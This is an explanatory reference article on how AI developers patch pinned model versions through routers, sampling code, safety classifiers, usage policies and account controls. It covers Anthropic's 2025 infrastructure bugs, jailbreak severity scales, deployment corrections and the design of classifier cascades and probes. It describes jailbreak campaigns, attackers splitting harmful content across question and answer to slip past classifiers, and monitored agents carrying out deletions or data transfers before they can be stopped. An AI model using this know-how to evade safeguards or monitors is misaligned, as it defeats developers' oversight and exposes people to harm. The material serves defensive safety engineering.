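# Patching a pinned AI model version without changing its weights

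## What a pinned model version fixes and what its developer can still change

A large language model such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to continue a piece of text. Training sets the weights, which then change only if somebody trains the model further or edits them directly. Most businesses that build on these models never have a copy of the weights. Their software sends text over the internet to the developer, the company that trained the model and runs it on its servers, and receives text in return. It does this through an API (application programming interface), and a company or programmer whose product uses the API is called an integrator.

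Each request names the model that should answer it. Some names always refer to a pinned snapshot, which is one version with one set of weights. Others are aliases, which the developer can redirect from one snapshot to a newer one. Integrators who want stability pin a snapshot, but that snapshot may turn out to have a flaw, such as giving dangerous help when a request is phrased in a certain way, or refusing harmless questions. The developer has promised to leave the weights alone. It can still change the serving layers, which are everything else between the user's request and the returned answer, and the rules on who may use the model and for what. A patch is a change to these layers or rules that is meant to remove or contain a flaw while the weights stay the same.

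### Snapshots, aliases and the reasons for pinning

A model's name does not always show whether it is a fixed snapshot or an alias. Before its 4.6 generation, Anthropic included the snapshot's date in the name. For example, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a snapshot from 29 September 2025, and claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version. Names from the 4.6 generation on have no date, and claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself the snapshot, although it looks like the older alias. Anthropic's documentation page *Model IDs and versioning* warns that people commonly mistake the new names for pointers to the latest version.

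Developers move aliases to new model versions quickly. When Claude 3.7 was new, Anthropic offered names ending in "-latest", typically switched them to a new snapshot within a week of its release, and recommended dated names for production software. OpenAI's chat-latest alias follows the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists updates to the alias in June, August, October and November.

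Integrators usually pin a model version because they have tested their product with it. They tune their prompts and code to one model's behavior, and OpenAI warns that even snapshots within one family can respond differently to the same prompt. A newer snapshot may be better overall but worse at the one task a product depends on. OpenAI gave this as its reason for allowing pinned versions in 2023, in a blog passage that a programmer quotes in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*. Pinning lets integrators choose when to test a newer version for regressions, which are things that worked before a change and fail after it, before customers encounter them. OpenAI's *API Overview* therefore recommends both pinning and running evals, which are automated tests of a model's output.

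Researchers pin model versions so that their results can be reproduced. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked for a dated snapshot of a GPT-5 chat model so that its behaviour would not change after results were published. Audits need pinned versions for a similar reason. A bank that has to explain in March an answer its software gave in October needs to know which model produced it, and it can't tell from a log that records only an alias.

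### The path of a request

The weights determine only the probability of each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), given the text so far. This is written p(next token | text so far; θ), where θ stands for the weights. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Pinning fixes θ, but a patch can still change the text that reaches the model, the rule for picking a token, whether the finished answer is released, and who may send a request.

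Suppose a tutoring company's app passes on a pupil's chemistry question. Developers arrange the steps differently and run some checks at the same time, but the order is roughly as follows.

The developer's servers first check the account. The request carries an API key, a secret string that ties it to a paying organisation, and the servers verify the key and apply the organisation's volume limits. OpenAI can make a key stop working within a few seconds of its being revoked. The tutoring company may also attach a safety identifier, a stable code for the pupil. OpenAI advises integrators to create this code by hashing an email address or internal user ID, to avoid sending personal information. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that access to its specialist cybersecurity models also requires prior approval of the organisation and project, and that the model an alias leads to depends on the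 same approval.

Next, an input classifier checks the question. This is a type of safety classifier, a smaller automated system that detects whether a request or an answer falls in a prohibited category. OpenAI introduced checks of this type with GPT-5, sorting requests by level of risk. A chemistry question may well trigger an extra check. OpenAI's help page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that an extra check can slow the answer down, and that a notice of one does not mean OpenAI has found a violation.

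The router then sends the request to a machine that runs the right model. If the integrator used an alias, the developer's system must already have translated it into a snapshot. As a safeguard, the developer may also route a flagged request to a different, usually less capable model. This is called a fallback.

The pupil's question usually follows a system prompt, which might tell the model to act as a patient tutor and give hints before solutions. Integrators write system prompts for their own products, and OpenAI trains its models to give these instructions priority over what the end user types. The developer can insert its own text in the same way. Since the probabilities depend on all the text so far, an added sentence can change the answer without changing θ. This is less reliable than a block, because the model may follow the sentence imperfectly.

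Sampling is the step that picks each token. The model's raw output is a score z for every candidate token, and the program commonly turns these scores into probabilities by computing exp(z/T) for each and dividing by the sum over all candidates. The lower the temperature T, the more the choice concentrates on the top-scoring tokens. Integrators used to set the temperature themselves, but according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, they must remove the setting from requests in which a GPT-6 model reasons before answering. The developer alone now controls the sampling rule for those requests.

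An output classifier checks the answer before or while it is sent. OpenAI may hold back a streamed answer, which would normally appear piece by piece, until an additional check has finished, and if the check fails, the user sees no text. For organisations whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain, OpenAI can also block individual cybersecurity requests, and the error can arrive in the middle of a stream. The system in OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* acts later, looking for agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) that misread their instructions in consequential situations. It can stop a conversation, but because it runs alongside the agent, the agent may finish a deletion or data transfer before the stop takes effect.

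Logging doesn't change the answer. The response to the tutoring company includes a request ID, and OpenAI recommends that integrators store it so that OpenAI's support staff can find the request later. Without such records, the developer would find it very hard to tell, weeks later, whether a bad answer came from the model or from another part of the system.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

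Anthropic is the more explicit of the two companies about the limits of its promise. It "does not update the weights or configuration" for a given model ID until it retires the ID, and it releases updated versions under new IDs. However, it says that parts of the serving infrastructure can change over time, namely the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic. Updates to these components occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour under an unchanged ID. Anthropic says integrators who notice a difference on a previously stable ID should first suspect such an update.

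Anthropic does not define "configuration" on the page. If classifiers and sampling logic can change while the configuration does not, the word must mean something narrower than every setting that affects an answer. The page does not say whether instructions injected by the developer are fixed or can change, and one could argue for either. "Minor" is also the developer's judgement. If a revised classifier begins to flag questions about laboratory solvents, most integrators will notice nothing, but the tutoring company will get refusals where it used to get answers. The promise limits what Anthropic may change but not how much a change may affect a particular integrator, so advance notice of classifier changes matters a great deal to people who run software on a pinned version.

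On its *GPT-6 Astra* page, which covers its flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI says it offers snapshots so that "performance and behavior remain consistent". Read literally, this promise about results is larger than Anthropic's commitment, but it is also vaguer, since OpenAI does not mention weights there or distinguish them from classifiers and routing. OpenAI lists only one name for the model on the page, gpt-6-astra, which has no date. Unlike Anthropic, it does not state there that a dateless name is a fixed snapshot.

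An OpenAI employee was more specific in June 2025, after the company cut the price of its o3 model. Some customers suspected quantization, which rounds weights to coarser values so that a model runs more cheaply, at some risk to its quality. Ted Sanders, a research manager, replied that the weights were the same and that OpenAI would give a changed model a new name in the API (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He made an exception for chatgpt-4o-latest, an alias whose underlying model openly changes. A staff member's comment is less authoritative than documentation, but this one addresses the integrators' concern.

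A model's behaviour can still change noticeably while its name stays the same. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later, according to its changelog, it fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded both models' understanding of images. It kept both names and recommended that integrators who send images rerun their evaluations. The changelog entry does not indicate whether the fix changed the weights or only the code that prepares images for the model. The fix was an improvement, but it made image test results from before 25 September out of date. In November, by contrast, OpenAI combined several existing models with software tailored to clinical questions and gave the combinations new names, such as gpt-6-astra-healthcare.

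It is hard for outsiders to tell which part has changed. A contributor to the OpenAI forum thread *Model comparison pages* accuses the company of nearly two years of "stealth changes" to versioned models. The post includes no test data, and an integrator who sees only answers could easily mistake a new classifier or sampling rule for new weights. OpenAI once offered a partial remedy. Its November 2023 guidance on reproducible outputs described a code in each response, the system fingerprint, that identifies the backend configuration. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, also tells customers to watch the fingerprint for backend changes. OpenAI promised only that outputs would be mostly identical when the fingerprint and settings matched.

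### Four remedies, and why they need the developer's servers

Some of a model's safeguards are in the weights and some are outside them. OpenAI describes both for GPT-6 Astra: it trained the model to respect security boundaries, and it deployed automated checks designed to block harmful responses. The training is frozen along with the snapshot. For repairs after release, the developer has four remedies:

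- Classifiers screen requests and answers, and the developer can retrain them or move the threshold at which they intervene.
- Injected instructions steer the model through the text it receives.
- A usage policy sets out what integrators and their users may do with the model, and gives the developer grounds to act when they do something else.
- Account controls limit, suspend or remove the access of particular organisations or users.

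All four depend on the developer being between the user and the weights. When someone downloads the weights and runs them on their own machines, no requests reach the developer, so it cannot screen them, insert instructions or suspend an account. The usage policy may still apply as licence terms, but the developer does not see the traffic, so it would have to learn of a breach some other way and then go to court.

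OpenAI publishes the weights of some of its models, including gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier that applies a policy written by the caller. UC San Diego's *Safety and security* guide shows programmers how to call this model through the university's own API. If OpenAI discovered a flaw in gpt-oss-safeguard, it could publish a corrected model and urge people to switch. The university could do more for its own users by putting a filter or an instruction in front of the model, because it controls the service they call. Anyone else with a copy of the weights could still run the model without either.

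## Tracing the flaw and choosing where to act

When someone reports a flaw in a pinned version, the developer has to find the cause before it can choose a patch. It first reproduces the flaw on the exact model ID in the report, then finds out whether the flaw comes from the weights or a serving layer. Next, it judges how severe the flaw is and chooses which layer to patch. It should also write down the condition under which it would stop patching and withdraw the version. It's best to do this before releasing the patch, because a team that has just spent a week on a patch will find it hard to judge whether the patch is good enough.

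### Reproducing the flaw

The test must use the pinned ID rather than an alias, with the same system prompt, settings and platform as the original request. A single attempt is weak evidence because sampling is random. If a flaw appears in a share r of requests, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − r)^n. A 95% chance of seeing the flaw requires about 373 attempts if it appears in 0.8% of requests, and 18 if it appears in 16%. Both rates occurred in a series of faults that Anthropic diagnosed in 2025.

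### Weights or serving layers: three bugs in Claude

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three overlapping bugs in its infrastructure.

The first was in the router. On 5 August it began sending 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a wrong server had answered a request, follow-up messages usually went to the same server. Some users therefore got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing. Stickiness would also mislead a tester who repeats a question within one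 conversation, so each attempt needs a new conversation.

On 25 August Anthropic deployed a faulty setting to the servers that run Claude on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might find Thai characters in the answer, or an obvious syntax error in code. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

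The remaining bug was in the sampling code. Before Claude picks a token, the program discards all but the most probable candidates, whose combined probability typically has to reach 0.99 or 0.999. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the program sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025, they rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been masking a second fault. To save time, the program used an approximate method to find the top candidates, and this method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

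Anthropic fixed all of this without a new model. It corrected the routing logic, rolled back the faulty TPU setting, and rolled back the sampling change before switching to an exact method for finding the top candidates. It could not reproduce the sampling bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled the change back there too, as a precaution. That seems right to me as a general policy, because failing to reproduce an intermittent fault is weak evidence that it is absent, and a rollback usually takes little effort.

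The post-mortem is Anthropic's own account, and outsiders cannot inspect the weights, but the pattern of the faults supports it. Fixed weights cannot explain why an established version gets worse on a particular day. Several models with different weights developed the same symptoms at about the same time. The TPU setting and the sampling bug did not affect Claude on other companies' cloud platforms. An integrator can make some of these comparisons without the developer's help by rerunning old tests and calling the same version through a second platform. The date when a user first notices a flaw can be misleading, however, because the flaw may have been in the weights since training.

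The developer has the access needed for a more direct test, which is to run the same weights with simple, exact sampling code and without classifiers or injected instructions. If the flaw is still there, it very probably comes from the weights. If it disappears, the developer restores the original components one at a time until it returns. Even this can fail. Anthropic's sampling bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on.

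On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first bug, Anthropic announced in its status report *Model output quality* (2025) that it had identified the causes. Its routine evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change. Comparing the dates of complaints with a log of every change to the serving layers would have helped investigators make that connection.

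If a serving layer caused the fault, the developer repairs that layer. The repair may still affect software that pins the model version. Anthropic, for example, warned that its exact method could slightly change which tokens pass the probability cut-off, and that a few users might want to retune their settings. If the fault comes from the weights, another layer has to compensate for it, and how much disruption is justified depends on how severe the fault is.

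### Judging severity

For jailbreaks, developers had no common measure of severity until recently. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post of 30 June about its model Claude Fable 5, proposed four criteria, which the company was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, including weaker AI models.
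- Breadth is the number of distinct offensive tasks for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little human effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily somebody can obtain the technique.

A few days later Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which Mitchell (2026) reported on 3 July in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. Anthropic adds up the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. If the score for capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0. Otherwise assessors may raise the calculated level, for example because no patch is likely soon, but they may never lower it.

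In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released a later version, called the Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0. It has nearly the same four criteria under slightly different names. Kumari, in *Explained*, says it is meant to help organisations decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, advises against relying on the framework before then.

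Suppose a researcher reports that a style of prompting gets a pinned model to search web software for security flaws, a task its safeguards should block. The table scores the researcher's report on the Forum's 0 to 3 scale, using the meanings of 0 and 3 that Tom's Hardware gives. The scores of 1 are estimates.

| Criterion | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 | What the developer finds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
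| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | Similar to a model without safeguards | Weaker public models find nine of the same ten flaws | 1 |
| Scope (breadth) | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of attack | Several types of flaw in web code, nothing else | 1 |
| Ease of deployment (weaponization) | An expert has to steer the model | A novice gets an automated attack with little effort | One attempt in five works, with some steering | 1 |
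| Ease of discovery (discoverability) | Needs great expense, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up | A public forum has the full description | 3 |

The total is 6 out of 12, and 3 of those points come from the public description. But the Forum uses capability gain to set both a minimum and a maximum for the rest, so this report should get a low rating. The developer could reasonably add the technique to the next routine update of its classifier. If the weaker models had found none of the ten flaws, the capability gain would be 2 or 3, and the public description would make the case urgent.

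Capability gain depends on what other tools and models are available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a famous software vulnerability from December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover it that month would have been serious, but the same jailbreak scores zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Ratings therefore need a date, and the developer should revisit them. I find it uncomfortable that a careless competitor can lower the rating of someone else's jailbreak. Once another public model gives the same help freely, the capability gain falls to zero, although the attacker gets as much help as before. The Forum partly answers this by saying that a jailbreak rated zero can still do harm, and that ordinary measures such as usage policies should deal with it.

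These criteria assume an attacker, so they don't fit faults like the 2025 bugs well. For such faults, the developer has to ask how often the fault occurs, how much harm each occurrence does and whether users can notice it. The developer should count affected users as well as affected requests. Misrouting affected at most 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in any hour, but about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

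### Choosing a layer

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, gave an early and still useful list of what a developer can do about a dangerous model after release. They borrowed the procedure around it from computer security, where teams prepare for incidents, monitor, act and then recover. Their list has five categories:

- User restrictions block particular people or groups, or admit only approved ones.
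- Frequency limits cap the number of prompts in a given time, or the number of users or applications.
- Capability and feature restrictions include filtering outputs, shortening the context window and stopping customers from fine-tuning the model.
- Use restrictions prohibit high-stakes applications or cut the model off from tools such as web browsing.
- Shutdown ranges from taking the model off the market to destroying it.

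Two of the measures the paper lists under these headings change the weights and so are not patches: removing a dangerous capability by further training, and producing a narrower model. The rest depend on the developer's servers, so the paper excludes openly released models.

One of the paper's hypothetical cases shows how a developer might match the remedy to the cause. A company raises its hourly limit on prompts, which makes it practical for the first time to run the model as an autonomous agent. Hostile groups then use such agents to cause political instability and steal trade secrets. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has already approved as safety-critical, such as emergency services. It can leave the weights unchanged because the higher limit made the misuse practical.

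Developers have since adopted much of this. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member firm has published a framework for its most capable models. These frameworks set capability thresholds in advance, and a model that reaches one gets extra scrutiny or safeguards. O'Brien and his co-authors also urged developers to share what they learned through the Forum. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* describes a March 2025 agreement under which members exchange information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks. In June 2026 Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, much like the security operations centres that O'Brien's paper recommends.

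Adoption is uneven. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* criticises most laboratories for excluding jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026, researchers ran the same attacks against four leading models and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest and none in the two strongest.

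The list doesn't tell a developer whether a given measure will work on a given flaw. Three conditions help with that; they are this reference's own synthesis. An outer layer can make up for a flaw in the weights if:

1. The layer can recognise the fault more cheaply than by doing the model's task again.
2. The developer has something acceptable to return instead of the faulty answer.
3. All traffic to the model passes through the layer.

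Suppose a pinned model sometimes copies a customer's full payment card number into its summary of a customer-service email. A short filter program can recognise this by looking for runs of digits of the right length and applying the standard checksum for card numbers, which rules out about nine in ten random strings. It can then return the same summary with most of the digits masked, which nearly every integrator would accept. If answers are streamed, the filter has to hold back a few tokens, because a number can arrive in pieces. Companies often sell one model through several clouds, as Anthropic does, and a filter on the developer's own API doesn't protect customers who use the model through other platforms. If the developer installs the filter on every platform, all traffic passes through it and this flaw meets all three conditions.

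Suppose the model leaves an important termination clause out of one in fifty summaries of long contracts. These summaries read well and contain nothing false, so to notice the omission, a checker would have to read the contract and decide what matters in it, which is most of the original task. The developer also has little to return instead. Refusing all long contracts would take away the service that customers pay for, and sending them all to another model would effectively replace the pinned version. Every request passes through the developer's servers, but that doesn't help when the other two conditions fail. An injected instruction to look for termination clauses might reduce the errors, but the developer could not tell from a single answer whether it had worked. Fixing flaws of this kind may require new weights.

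When several layers would work, the developer should usually choose the one that affects the fewest harmless requests. Masking card numbers changes a handful of summaries. Suspending everyone who uploads customer emails would also contain the flaw, but it would block far more harmless requests.

### Setting a condition for withdrawal

A patch may fail, or it may work only by blocking so much that the version is no longer useful. The developer then has to consider withdrawing the version, which is disruptive for a pinned model because other software depends on it. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a sudden shutdown could lead to deaths. They contrast this with two early withdrawals that came before much other software depended on the models. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours, and Meta took its science model Galactica offline after three days.

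The paper therefore recommends that developers set thresholds in advance and agree with safety-critical customers on what will happen when service stops. In its example, somebody demonstrably uses a model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The company calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model running only for approved safety-critical users and moves everybody else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem. The paper would let software block the pathogen design itself, since the harm may be done once the text is sent, but it expects people to decide cases that the thresholds don't cover. It also cites Toyota's production line, where any worker can stop production by pulling a cord. An AI company could similarly let more than one team suspend a version.

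The thresholds in today's published frameworks do only part of this job. The Frontier Model Forum's list of core components includes adding safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, but not withdrawing a released version when the safeguards fail. If a framework has no condition for withdrawal, someone outside the company may make the decision, as happened in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 over a jailbreak. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) described the jailbreak's severity as still contested.

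A usable condition includes a measurement, a deadline, a person who decides and a replacement. For the card-number flaw, the head of security might suspend the version if more than one summary in 100,000 still contains an unmasked number 72 hours after the filter goes live. Requests would then go to the previous version. The measurement has to be feasible within the deadline. By the same formula as before, auditors would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no unmasked number to be 95% confident that the rate is below that limit. They would also need a method other than the filter's own pattern check, because that check would miss the same numbers the filter missed.

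## Training and updating the classifiers around a model

A short program can detect payment card numbers by their fixed pattern, but requests for help with a chemical weapon can come in any language and wording, and they share much of their vocabulary with chemistry homework. To recognise these requests, developers usually train a fairly small language model further on labelled examples. The resulting classifier has its own weights, separate from those of the pinned model.

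### From written rules to a working filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic builds such classifiers, starting from a set of rules in ordinary language that the company calls a constitution. The rules for chemical weapons prohibit help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals and with scaling up their production. They also list what the model may do, such as explain high-school chemistry or the properties of household chemicals. Without this list, the classifier tends to block anything that sounds like chemistry.

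A language model then writes questions and answers for every category in the rules. Anthropic uses a version without safety training for this, since an ordinary one would refuse to write the harmful examples. Each example gets its label from the category it was written for, so nobody has to label thousands of conversations by hand. Other programs translate and paraphrase the examples and combine them with known jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce what its safeguards should block). This variety keeps the classifier from relying on particular words. Anthropic also adds a large pool of harmless conversations from contractors, not from its users.

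An input classifier learns to predict the label from the whole question. An output classifier's task is harder because it must judge an unfinished answer. After every token, it calculates p(harmful | tokens so far), the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Training compares each of these probabilities with the label of the complete answer and adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce the error. As training goes on, Anthropic gradually replaces the probability at each token with the highest one so far in the answer. This matches how the classifier is used in service, where a single high score permanently ends the answer.

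The classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system blocks. Anthropic tried many pairs of thresholds for its input and output classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding set limits on refusals of harmless requests. One limit was that the refusal rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT.

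The last choice is where to put the classifier. An input classifier can block a request before the model starts answering, but it has to predict from the request what the answer will contain. A classifier on the output can check the answer itself, though it may misclassify the answer without the question. Anthropic's 2025 system used both. In a sample of attacks from Anthropic's own tests, about 14% succeeded against the model's safety training alone. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

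Sharma and his co-authors also tried training the model itself to resist attacks that had succeeded. In preliminary experiments, the improvement didn't reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to code. So for this type of flaw, being unable to change the weights may not be much of a disadvantage.

### What the 2025 system could do

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field. The attackers had ten test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the attackers spent 4,720 hours trying, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The attackers submitted 113 reports, and none described a technique that got answers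 to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

The prototype was unusable, though, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic then expanded the list of permitted topics, reset the thresholds and used a smaller model for the classifiers. With rules that covered only chemical weapons, the new version blocked over 95% of attacks of kinds missing from its training data, while the model's safety training alone blocked 14%. It refused an additional 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 conversations (about 19) and increased the computation needed for an answer by 23.7%. With broader rules covering all four types of weapon, the same method refused about 1.74% of traffic. A developer can therefore reduce false positives considerably by narrowing the rules.

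Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) states that in a later public challenge, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions and four got through all eight. Those four took 50 hours on average, and none took less than an estimated 33. Anthropic counts only one universal jailbreak from its bug bounty, perhaps because someone can get through eight questions by using several different techniques. Anthropic used larger classifiers in the challenge than it later deployed and allowed them more false positives, so it warned that its deployed system might be easier to break.

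### The cheaper system of January 2026

The 2025 system judged questions and answers separately, and attackers learned to disguise harmful exchanges so that neither half looked harmful alone. In response, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced an exchange classifier that first checks the question, then keeps checking the question and answer together as the model writes. Anthropic's existing input classifiers worked well on whole exchanges without special training. But a larger classifier now had to process every answer, which raised the cost of running the safeguards by half.

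To reduce computation, the researchers divided the work between two classifiers. The first uses little compute and checks every exchange. It passes suspicious ones to a second, more compute-intensive classifier, which decides whether to block them. Many false positives are acceptable at the first stage because it never blocks an exchange itself. In the first version of this cascade, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage.

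The final version replaces the lightweight classifier with a linear probe. While a model computes its next token, it produces intermediate numbers called activations, which it normally discards. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum s into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−s)). For the version of Google's Gemma 3 model with 27 billion weights, the probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion operations, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

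A probe this simple needs careful training. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training pulls the score for the shared paragraph towards 50%, because the paragraph is labelled "harmful" in one answer and "harmless" in the other. Cunningham's team instead gave most weight in training to the tokens where the probe was already most confident of harm, so the harmless opening has little effect. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't set off an alarm.

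The probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, so the second stage combines their scores. The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A high-risk finding is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk findings | Live traffic refused |
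|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with linear probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier and, by Anthropic's estimate, adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model. The evidence that it is harder to break is weaker. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found no universal jailbreak, but the counts in the table are small. If the final system had been exactly as vulnerable as the 2025 design, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk findings on average, and there would have been one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed some test questions and rewards between campaigns. No bounty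 hunter got the two-stage cascade without the probe to answer every question in about as much detail as an unguarded model, but expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with considerable effort and automated tools.

The improvement for ordinary users is smaller than the 87% drop Anthropic reports, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05% for the new system. The first figure comes from the sample of 5,000 conversations and the chemical-weapons rules. The second is the share of live requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the new system flagged in December 2025, in a trial where it ran alongside the service without blocking anything. By the time of the 2026 paper, the older design as deployed refused only 0.073% of requests, which makes the drop about a third. Two of the intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions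 than the separate classifiers did, so chemists and biologists may notice less improvement than the average user.

A probe works on the activations of one model, so a developer that serves five pinned snapshots has to train five probes. A separate classifier reads text and can protect several models at once. Retraining a model can change its activations for a given text and make its probe out of date, but this should not happen with a pinned snapshot.

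### Which steps a patch repeats

A developer rarely has to build a classifier from the beginning to repair it. How much work it repeats depends on what went wrong:

| Problem | Written rules | Examples | Training | Threshold | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new attack gets prohibited content | Keep | Add variants of the attack | Repeat | Set again | Keep |
| Harmless questions get refused | Add a permitted topic | Add harmless examples close to the boundary | Repeat | Set again | Keep |
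| The developer prohibits a new topic | Add a category | Generate a new set | Repeat | Set again | Keep |
| Harm shows only when question and answer are read together | Keep | Possibly add some | May not be needed | Set again | Change to whole exchange |
| An emergency leaves no time to train | Keep | Keep | Skip | Lower for now | Keep |

The threshold has to be set again after every round of training because a score of 0.8 from the new classifier may not mean the same thing as 0.8 from the old one. Lowering the threshold is the fastest repair, but it also blocks more harmless requests and does little against an attack that the classifier scores near zero.

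New attacks are the most urgent case, and at first the developer may have only one example to learn from. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a defence works when it is updated from one example, using six known types of attack and three language models protected by an input classifier. For each type, a language model turned a single successful attack into up to 1,000 variations aimed at other harmful requests, and the researchers trained the classifier on these together with harmless questions. The success rate of attacks of the same type fell by a factor of more than 240. When the researchers altered the attacks in ways the classifier had not encountered, the rate still fell by a factor of more than 15.

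Most of this improvement depended on the variations. When the classifier trained on only the original examples, about 12% of attacks still succeeded on average over both kinds of test, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on the full set. The researchers also had a language model write text patterns, like the one in the card-number filter, to match the attacks. These worked well against the same type of attack but deteriorated much more than the classifier when the attack changed, because an attacker who knows that a filter looks for a pattern can write text that doesn't match it.

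Refusals of harmless WildChat questions rose only slightly. As Peng and colleagues acknowledge, this result probably makes the method look a little better than it is. The retrained classifier had an advantage on the test because it had trained on harmless WildChat questions, while the original had most likely never trained on WildChat.

Anthropic later tried the method on attacks by people. It took about 16,000 prompts from its 2025 red-teaming, sorted them by date and trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half. On the later half, the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. This test is closer to real use than the benchmark, because the test attacks came after the ones used for training. But those people were attacking the old classifier. Attackers can probe a patch once it is live and adapt to it, and the experiment doesn't measure how long the improvement would last if they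 did.

Anthropic also reported that the repair raised the false positive rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%, or 36 more blocked questions per 1,000. The company thought it could correct this by adding harmless examples of advanced biology.

### Classifiers that read the policy each time

Another kind of classifier can be updated without retraining. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, receives the caller's policy with each request, reasons about how it applies to the content and returns a label. If the filter blocks a tutoring company's questions about laboratory solvents, the company can add a sentence to the policy that permits them, and the change takes effect with the next request. OpenAI first built this approach for internal use, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. In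 March 2026 OpenAI published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, which its *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) describes as prompts for the same model.

According to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger version got 46.3% on an internal accuracy test and the smaller one 43.6%. The test gives the model several policies at once and counts a reply as correct only if every label is right, so even a classifier that was right 90% of the time on each of seven unrelated policies would score about 48%. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 reasoning model scored 43.2% on the same test, and the Safety Reasoner that OpenAI uses internally scored 52.2%.

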